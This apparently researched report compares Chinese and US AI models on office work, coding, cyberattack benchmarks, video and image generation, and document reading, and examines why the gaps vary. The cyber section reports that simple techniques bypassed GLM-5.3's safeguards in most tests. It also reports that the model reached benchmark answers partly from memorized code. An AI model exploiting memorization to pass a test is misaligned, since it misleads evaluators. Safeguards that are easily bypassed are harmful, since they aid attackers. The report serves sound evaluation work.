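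Surge's marking probably magnifies the differences between models. An attempt at a tax assignment passes only if it meets at least 95% of a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain. On a rubric with 20 items, a model can miss only one. If each item is independent, a model that gets 90% of items right will pass 39% of the time, and one that gets 80% right will pass 7% of the time. The weaker model's work could still be useful to an accountant who checked it. Surge doesn't say on its leaderboard whether people or an AI model apply the rubric.

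Surge's results also call for caution because developers that buy its data may do better on its tests. *How to game the METR plot* names Surge among the vendors that developers could pay for tasks like METR's. But Surge doesn't rank Chinese models low on everything. In its Antidote ranking, where doctors, lawyers and engineers judge the models' answers to everyday questions, K3 is 22 points behind Fable 5 and 50 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, the experts would prefer K3's answer to Fable 5's about 47% of the time.

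Even the best US models cannot yet do office work reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A Chinese model that caught up with the best US models would still need a good deal of supervision.

### Does length predict the lag?

Surge's results are the strongest evidence that Chinese models do worse on longer work. GLM-5.3 nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra on spreadsheet questions, but on finance tasks Astra's odds of success were almost five times as high. The same company ran both tests, and the subject matter overlaps.

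Coding results from mid-2026 are mixed on whether the gap is wider on long tasks. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored half as much as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, which tests long projects, but 81% to Opus 4.8's 85% on terminal tasks. Opus 4.8's odds of success were 2.4 times GLM-5.2's on the long projects and 1.3 times on the terminal tasks. But GPT-5.5 did no better than GLM-5.2 on SWE-Marathon, and a month later Kimi K3 came first on it in Moonshot's own results.

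Other results for GLM-5.2 contradict the idea, because its longest lag was on the test with the shortest tasks. Hindustan Times reported that the model was a year behind on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that test common sense, and about seven months behind on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On Artificial Analysis's new office test, it was less than two months behind OpenAI.

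Long tasks are also more likely than short ones to come with vague instructions and call for judgement, as in Surge's healthcare test, where the model has to work out what needs doing. Hindustan Times noted that Chinese models tend to struggle with open-ended problems and with work that requires sustained independent judgement. US models have trouble with these too. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

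There is too little evidence to show that length by itself makes Chinese models lag further behind. Score gaps are often wider on long tasks, as expected if errors compound over many steps, but the lags range from under two months to about eight, much like those on other kinds of test. A better check would compare the same Chinese and US models on similar tasks that differed mainly in length. METR's tasks come closest to this, but as of May 2026 its published time horizons included no Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking.

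## Cyber operations

The best Chinese models of mid-2026 trailed US models by about four to seven months on most hacking tests, a lag no longer than on many other kinds of work. But on some of these tests they scored less than half as high as the leading US models.

### What the tests measure

In ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model has to produce a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for software already known to be vulnerable, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*. Some other cyber tests require the model to find flaws. The 41 tasks in ExploitBench use real flaws from 2024 onwards in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The 16 milestones range from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of available milestones that the model reaches, so a model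 can get a respectable score without completing an exploit.

In capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, the model has to break into a deliberately weak program and retrieve hidden text. CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond is based on 285 difficult CTF puzzles.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network with vulnerabilities built in. "The Last Ones", a range that UK AISI uses, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

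### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 didn't reach the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 tasks, so all its points were for partial progress. The strongest US models reached that outcome on an average of 20 tasks. The sample is small, but a model that could complete 7% of such exploits would have only about a one-in-20 chance of failing all 41.

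In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 40%.

The assessment was preliminary, and the two institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted. The simulated network also had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target deliberately built in. K3's one success shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in, but not that it could get past a security team.

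K3 did worse on cyber tests than on general tests. The Decoder suggests this may be because K3 learned from the outputs of Claude models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests.

### A short lag and a large score gap

CAISI published these cyber results in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. Scores are percentages with standard errors.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
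|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | none | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind on both tests. Mythos Preview's odds of reaching an ExploitBench milestone were about five times GLM-5.2's, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a CTF puzzle were almost four times GLM-5.2's. K3's later score of 32% on ExploitBench would also have been lower than those of all three US models, so K3 probably lagged by more than three months on that test.

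Despite these gaps, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a little over four months behind US models, compared with six months behind overall.

The lag is short but the score gap is large because US models improved quickly at hacking in those four months. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the CTF puzzles, and GPT-5.5, released 11 weeks later, solved 71%. That improvement accounts for about 25 of the 31 points by which GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5. The other six or so points reflect the fact that CAISI's match between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is approximate. The match comes from a separate IRT fit for cyber, which includes older tests as well as these two.

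UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023. It warned that open-weight developers might not match these jumps as quickly as they had matched earlier models.

### Short tasks and whole attacks

UK AISI tested Chinese open-weight models and American closed models on both short tasks and long simulated attacks. Because the same models did both, the results are some of the better evidence on whether Chinese models lag further behind on longer work.

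The 70 short tasks tested particular skills. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

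Both models did worse on The Last Ones, a cyber range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, longer than UK AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. UK AISI also treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. But the security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model did better on short, bounded tasks than on multi-stage attacks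 or open-ended research. Cyber tests therefore support the common belief that Chinese models trail further on long tasks somewhat better than coding tests do, although the extra lag was only two or three months.

The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. At list prices, one long attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on short tasks that both solved every time. A buyer could afford many more attempts with V4 Pro, but extra attempts help little on an attack the model never completes.

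The lag was shorter in 2026, but the score gap was about the same as in 2025. That year, CAISI tested models on Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%, a 34-point gap, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. A year later, GLM-5.2 trailed by 31 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, though the puzzles were different.

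### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

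GLM-5.3 is well behind the US model Claude Mythos 5 at building exploits, according to Z.ai's figures. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 made much better use of the extra four hours, completing another 66 tasks compared with 25 for GLM-5.3.

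Even so, 54.4% is more than double GLM-5.2's score, and Z.ai achieved it without a new base model. The company attributed the improvement entirely to later training, which included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A low cyber score like K3's may therefore reflect what the developer trained the model for as much as the model's general capability.

Outside testers have since confirmed much of the improvement. A CAISI assessment published on 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model so far in cyber operations. CAISI estimated the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a lag of six to seven months.

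Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, its model from April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

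Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation, so it has reasons to stress the danger of an open-weight Chinese model. But Z.ai's and CAISI's figures also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, with scores of 54.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench. The much lower rates of 12% and 14% in Anthropic's run count only complete exploits. Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 came out, which fits CAISI's estimate, and Mythos 5 was already well ahead of it.

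Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios show a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models also completed 12 of 12 in another round. The scenarios differed between rounds, so the scores are only roughly comparable. US models had also struggled with such attacks not long before. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex, released six months before GLM-5.3, completed none.

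### Finding flaws

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym could come partly from memorized code. The security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it isn't clear that memory helps Chinese models more than US ones.

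In November the Israeli company A Security avoided this problem by building new web applications with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, as did Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85.

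These results are good evidence that Chinese models can compete at finding flaws in ordinary web applications. They are weaker evidence of parity with the US frontier, because A Security tested no Anthropic model. Its software also gave every model the same 100 leads, so the models did less of the work of deciding where to look.

As in coding, the scaffold can matter more than the model. On a Semgrep test that involved finding one type of access-control flaw, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%.

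### What ordinary users can get

When CAISI and UK AISI tested the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and K3, they compared them with US models whose system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block dangerous requests, were switched off. The public versions have these filters on, so the US scores reflect more capability than most customers can use.

In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to continue, although it refused most openly malicious requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Someone without special access may therefore get more help with an attack from GLM-5.3 than from a more capable US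 model.

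## Images, video and visual understanding

"Multimodal" covers at least three abilities: generating images and video, understanding images and documents, and acting on what is on a screen. In video, Chinese models led several leaderboards during 2026 and were about level with Google's best at the end of the year, contrary to the common belief that they lag. In still images, the best Chinese models did trail, by seven months or more. User reports suggest that Chinese models read documents well but are worse at operating a computer screen, though this evidence is limited and partly out of date.

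### How votes become ratings

Most rankings of video models come from blind votes, much like Code Arena's ranking of web pages. Voters compare two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which. In text-to-video the prompt is a written description, while in image-to-video the model animates a picture.

Leaderboards convert the votes into Elo ratings, which use the same 400-point scale as CAISI's ability scores. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the chance that a voter prefers its clip is:

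P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Voters should prefer the leading model's clip 52% of the time if it leads by 12 points, 64% if it leads by 100 and 85% if it leads by 300. *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* treats models within 30 to 50 points of each other as essentially tied. With enough votes, a smaller gap can still reflect a real preference, but few customers would notice the difference.

Ratings can be compared only within a single leaderboard. Artificial Analysis fixes one model on each board at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it, so Seedance 2.0's ratings of 1,211 on one of its boards and 1,121 on another don't show that the model got worse.

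The voters also differ. For video with sound, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* uses only evaluators the company has vetted, while Arena relies on public votes. Both measure which clip people prefer. Voters may miss a ball bouncing wrongly, and a short clip can't show whether a character would look the same ten shots later.

### The video rankings

In late January 2026, US models held the first seven places for text-to-video on Arena (2026). The best models from Google and OpenAI tied at 1,370, and the best Chinese model, from Alibaba, scored 1,266. At those scores, voters would have preferred either US model to Alibaba's about 65% of the time.

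Chinese models closed the gap in video generation within months. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Seedance 2.0 reached Arena ratings of 1,460 on text-to-video and 1,454 on image-to-video in the spring, with Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 just behind on both. Arena still labelled these ratings preliminary. In June, both models were far ahead of the best US model on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

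The table gives ratings from several boards. Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 came out in October, so only the December row includes it.

| Board | Best US model | Seedance | Kling | Best other Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video, Arena, 1 December | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 1,510 | Seedance 2.5, 1,495 | Kling 4.0, 1,498 | MiniMax H3, 1,495 |
| Image-to-video with sound, Artificial Analysis, October | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, 1,132 | Seedance 2.5, 1,138 | Kling 3.0 Omni, 1,004 | MiniMax H3, 1,140 |
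| Text-to-video with sound, Artificial Analysis, June | Veo 3.1, 1,094 | Seedance 2.0, 1,211 | Kling 3.0 Omni, 1,099 | HappyHorse-1.0, 1,211 |
| Text-to-video without sound, Artificial Analysis, June | Grok Imagine Video, 1,233 | Seedance 2.0, 1,273 | Kling 3.0, 1,250 | HappyHorse-1.0, 1,357 |

Google has since caught up. According to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API*, its Gemini Omni Flash led Arena's video generation ranking in mid-2026, though Seedance 2.0 was 30 points ahead of it at video editing. Its successor, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, took first place on both of Arena's generation boards in November, but it leads Kling by only 12 points on the image-to-video board.

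Where Chinese text-to-video models stand at the end of the year is less clear. Alibaba's Wan 3.0, released in August, led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for video with sound at 1,242, according to Build Fast with AI's *Best AI Video Models 2026*. But ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in mid-November Seedance's two latest versions were sixth and seventh on Arena's main video leaderboard and Wan 3.0 was eighth. The two sites use different voters and prompts, so both rankings may be accurate.

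Adding sound doesn't seem to put Chinese models at a disadvantage. In October, Google's Gemini Omni Flash ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for silent image-to-video, 12 points ahead of MiniMax H3, from the Shanghai company MiniMax. With sound, the top seven models scored too closely to rank. Five were Chinese, one was from Google and one was from the German company Black Forest Labs.

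Chinese developers have a clearer lead among open-weight models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* leaderboard, MiniMax H3 had 1,159 points in November. H3 Flex, from the US company Pika, was second with 1,124, but Pika apparently built it on MiniMax's model, judging by its name. The best open model with no apparent link to H3 had 939 points, so voters would prefer H3's clips to that model's 78% of the time.

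Google's video model is cheaper than the two Chinese models here, the reverse of the usual pattern for text models. Arena gives a median cost per video of $0.70 for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, $1.54 for Kling 4.0 and $2.31 for Seedance 2.5. The clips may differ in length, so these aren't exact comparisons of value.

### Length, physics and control

In a June essay in Huxiu, Wang listed clip length and built-in sound among the weaknesses of Chinese video models. Neither weakness was still evident by the autumn.

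Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds of video at once and accepts up to 50 reference images, clips and sounds (DoNews, *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* [roughly, "How will Kling respond to Seedance 2.5's ambitions?"], 2026). Wan 3.0 also reaches 30 seconds. Google's limit is 15 seconds, up from ten in the previous version (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). These are the makers' specifications. They show that Chinese models can produce longer clips, but not whether the quality lasts to the end of the clip.

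Researchers at the University of Hong Kong rated 12 video models on visual consistency, physical realism, appearance, instruction-following, sound quality and how well the sound matched the picture. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Seedance 2.0 Pro came first on all six. Its overall score with sound was 3.86 out of 5, against 3.51 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 3.35 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro.

This is good evidence that Seedance's high ratings don't come only from attractive pictures. It is weaker evidence about the current gap, because both US models were old by the time the results came out in October. Google had moved on to Gemini Omni, and OpenAI had given up on Sora.

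Physical realism remains a problem for both US and Chinese video models. Google acknowledges that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash struggles with fast sport and complex physics, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026). In January, The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026) described a test of two US models, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and two Chinese ones, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. In about a third of the clips, the dancer's appearance changed between frames, or the limbs or movement looked wrong. The results were still much better than those of the testers' first attempts in late 2024.

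The best-supported part of Wang's criticism concerns consistency between shots. In November, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (roughly, "Tested: which model should you use for AI video?") described users' complaints that characters' faces changed between shots, noodles moved unnaturally and shop signs showed garbled Chinese. Its test covered four Chinese models and no US ones, so it can't show whether Google's model would have done better. The testers spent about 100 yuan on just a few clips. A model that needs several attempts per usable shot can therefore cost far more than its list price suggests.

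Google's control features are also strong. A user can change the lighting, the background or a product in a finished clip with a follow-up instruction, without generating the whole clip again. In Google's own comparisons, human raters preferred Gemini Omni Flash for video editing, but on a set of 355 image-and-text pairs it tied for first with Kling and xAI's Grok Imagine Video. Google had an incentive to choose tests that favoured its model, so the tie with Kling is more informative than the wins.

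### Who still sells video models

OpenAI withdrew from video in 2026. It closed its Sora app early in the year, and Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026) lists the end of Sora's API among the summer's changes. Google and xAI still sell video models, as do smaller US companies such as Runway and Luma, and Nvidia publishes open-weight ones. Microsoft and Meta both have models in Artificial Analysis's top ten for still images, but neither has one in its top ten for video.

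OpenAI's best video model had tied for first on Arena in January, so the company didn't leave because voters disliked its videos. Cost is a more likely reason. DoNews reports rough estimates that Sora cost $15 million a day to run, while its app earned about $1.4 million in its first year. These figures may be unreliable, because the article confuses Sora 2, released in September 2025, with the original Sora of early 2024. But the app would have lost money even at a hundredth of the estimated running cost.

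The Chinese brokerage GF Securities, which DoNews also cites, argued that US companies had moved resources from video to coding and other areas, and that Google's updates to Veo had slowed. The rankings are consistent with this, as Google fell well behind in the spring, when its best video model dated from January, and regained the lead on Arena once it released a new one.

Chinese companies had stronger reasons to keep investing. According to the Hong Kong researchers, producers in mainland China released about 430,000 "microdramas", serials with very short episodes, in the first eight months of 2026. More than 90% of new projects used generative AI. In November, Kuaishou announced that outside investors had put 19.8 billion yuan into Kling, valuing the business at about $18 billion. A company that had just tied for first place chose to stop competing, so the Chinese lead in spring 2026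 probably reflected priorities as well as skill.

### Training data and copyright

Training material from ByteDance's and Kuaishou's short-video platforms is probably not the main cause of China's success. Other developers may lack such material, but the two companies don't clearly beat rivals without these platforms. In October, MiniMax H3, Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Max and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 were within two points of each other on image-to-video with sound, and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 was more than 130 points below all three. Google also owns YouTube, so access to a large video platform isn't a uniquely Chinese advantage.

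A platform may also help a company learn what people want from a video model. In *Seedance 2.0*, ByteDance describes its image and video models as widely integrated into its own products. Wide use gives the company many chances to learn, but it doesn't show how much the platform helps.

Looser treatment of copyright is another possible cause. 72news.ru's *Китайская нейросеть обошла американских конкурентов по качеству видео* (2026) ("Chinese neural network beats American rivals on video quality") reports that the biggest Hollywood studios began fighting to protect their rights after Seedance 2.0 appeared. The Hong Kong researchers also tested how models responded to harmful or infringing requests, and Seedance 2.0 Pro ranked only sixth for safety. MiniMax's Hailuo-2.3 was the safest model but ranked ninth for quality.

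A model that refuses fewer requests can make clips that its rivals won't, and customers may value that. But it isn't clear that this raised Seedance's scores for physical realism or consistency. The dispute also doesn't show that ByteDance trained on more copyrighted film than its US competitors did. Another reason for doubt is that ByteDance's image models trail US ones, even though the company has the same platform and faces the same laws for still images.

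### Still images

US models took the first 13 places on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in late September 2026.

| Place | Model | Developer | Released | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1,195 |
| 4 | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | xAI | August 2026 | 1,153 |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | August 2026 | 1,148 |
| 6 | Nano Banana 2 | Google | February 2026 | 1,124 |
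| 11 | Nano Banana Pro | Google | November 2025 | 1,100 |
| 14 | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | Alibaba | July 2026 | 1,088 |
| 15 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | July 2026 | 1,079 |

Voters would prefer OpenAI's best images to Alibaba's about 65% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro came out eight months after Nano Banana Pro, the first US model to rate at least as high, which gives a lag of eight months. The lag would be longer under a stricter rule that counts only US models that Alibaba's model had clearly matched.

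Chinese developers haven't always been behind in still images. ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, released in September 2025, has 1,028 points on the same board, slightly more than the 1,010 of OpenAI's GPT Image 1, the best US model released before it. Two months later, Google released Nano Banana Pro, which scores 72 points higher than Seedream. The gap in still images therefore opened while Chinese developers were closing the gap in video.

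One possible reason is that image generators have started to rely on language models. Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) explains that GPT Image 2 uses a GPT-5-series reasoning model to plan the layout, position the objects and check spelling before it draws. GPT Image 2 led Arena by more than 240 points when it came out in April, the largest gap in the leaderboard's history according to the article. If planning explains this lead, a developer with a stronger reasoning model also has an advantage in image generation, but the article doesn't test this by switching the planning off.

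ByteDance released a stronger model, Seedream 5.5, in November. It entered Arena's image ranking in 11th place with 1,296 points, the highest of any Chinese model, according to ITHome. In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, released in April 2026, had 1,386 points on that ranking, and Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, had 1,245. If the ratings haven't drifted much since, Seedream 5.5 has passed Google's model but not OpenAI's, so it trails by at least seven months.

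As with video, Chinese developers do better among models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 was the best open-weight image model in September, with 1,035 points to 993 for Nvidia's best. The Chinese models are also cheaper. A thousand images cost about $211 with GPT Image 2.5 and $40 with Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro.

### Reading documents and operating a screen

Generating images and understanding them are different tasks, so a model that draws well may still misread an invoice. Reading a document includes recognising printed text, following the structure of tables and picking out the right numbers.

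Chinese models seem to be good at extracting structured data from documents. Huxiu describes a user's test on 1,000 documents in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL was about 75% accurate, close to OpenAI's GPT-4o and better than Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and a specialised system from Mistral. The 32-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter one, so a company could process its documents on fairly modest hardware.

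But GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and both countries have released many stronger models since. The test shows that a Chinese model was good enough for a common office job, but it doesn't show that Chinese models now match the US frontier at reading documents. It also doesn't cover visual reasoning, such as solving a geometry problem from a diagram.

Operating a computer through its screen is harder than interpreting a screenshot. The model receives a screenshot, chooses an action, and gives the position where the computer should click or type. It then repeats the process with a new screenshot. A model can interpret the page correctly and still fail by clicking slightly to the left of a button. If it doesn't detect the mistake, it may keep repeating the same click.

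According to Wang, people who used Chinese models to control software reported that the models got stuck in loops and misjudged positions on the screen. Wang considered US models more mature at this work.

Kimi K3, released after Wang's essay, did better, ranking second to Claude Fable 5 at its release on tests of visual agents (models that act on what they see). That made at least one Chinese model competitive with most US models at this kind of work, though the ranking doesn't show how far it trailed Claude. The claim that Chinese models lag at operating screens is therefore plausible for everyday reliability, where users report the most trouble, but much less certain for the best Chinese models on benchmarks.

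## Why the gap differs from one kind of task to another

Four causes could make the gap uneven. Chinese developers may train more for public tests, learn from US models' outputs, concentrate on skills a computer can mark, or lack the computing power for some kinds of training. Each would produce small gaps on some tests and large gaps on others, so each can be checked against the results.

### Training for public tests

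Training on a public test's questions (contamination) or on very similar tasks can inflate a model's score. If Chinese models benefit more from this than US models, they should trail further on private tests than on public tests of the same skill. Their scores should also drop more than US models' scores on newly written questions.

The broadest comparison is Håvard Tveit Ihle's analysis of May 2026, the source of the lags of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. It uses eight private benchmarks, nine public ones and about 110 measurements. On most benchmarks, Ihle set a threshold at every five percentage points. Each lag is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, so each of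 those thresholds counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Leaving out open models from countries other than China hardly changes the results from July 2024 onwards.

The private and public tests also contain different kinds of problems, though. The public ones include GPQA Diamond, school mathematics and older tests of general knowledge, while the private ones include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and the trick questions of SimpleBench. All three tests that Ihle classed as reasoning are private. If Chinese models were worse at unfamiliar problems, the analysis would give much the same result even without any training on public questions.

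Poor third-party hosting of Chinese models and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath may also explain some of the lag on private benchmarks. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

WeirdML, which Ihle runs himself, avoids some of these problems because every model works in the same setup, writing programs for 19 unusual machine-learning tasks with five tries at each. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that no open model had caught up with o1 on WeirdML about 11 months after o1-preview's release, though a Qwen3 model had passed o1 on Epoch's general index by then. But in June 2026 GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on WeirdML, close to CAISI's six-month estimate for the model overall, so a private test doesn't always show a much longer lag.

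A new edition of a competition is a cleaner check because it tests the same skill with different questions. In 2025 the researcher Gavin Leech compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US school mathematics competition. Seven Chinese models scored 21% lower on average on the 2025 edition, and 12 Western models scored 10% lower. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, so the new questions weren't harder for people. If the two groups of models coped equally well with new questions, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in 11 (p = 0.09).

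Individual models vary widely around these averages. MiniMax's M1 lost 28% of its score, while a large Qwen3 model lost only 2%. GPT-4o, which fell from 15 points to six, accounts for almost half of the average Western drop. Without it, the Western drop is only 6%, which makes the difference between Chinese and Western models larger. However, Leech found a much smaller difference when he used scores from two other testers. One set showed drops of 19% for Chinese models and 16% for Western ones, and the other showed about 11% for both. Both sets included many weak models.

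The 2026 competitions can't settle the matter, because the best models from both countries score close to 100% on them. DeepSWE can't settle it either, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell as much on the newly written tasks as the scores of several Chinese models did.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used newer agentic tests to limit memorisation. On its combined score, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. An earlier generation of open models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview on reasoning tests. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for Chinese models' good agentic scores in 2026.

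Training on tasks that closely resemble the test is much harder to rule out. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can easily raise a public score by building such tasks. They still prefer Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though K3 beats it on their combined score.

### Learning from US models

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. A developer can choose which skills to copy by choosing what to ask the stronger model. Many developers use distillation legitimately. For example, Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image model into smaller versions, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

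Some skills are easier to copy because more of the work is visible in the stronger model's output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that developers using Claude through the API can see its tool calls and the code it writes. A rival can run that code, keep the attempts that pass tests and train on them, a form of distillation. The visible answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the reasoning, which is the valuable part. Their safeguards also block many requests for advanced hacking. Distillation should therefore help most with coding and tool use, less with difficult mathematics and least with cyber attacks.

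DeepSeek's experiments show how well skills transfer when the reasoning is visible. It trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports the results below. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
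| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

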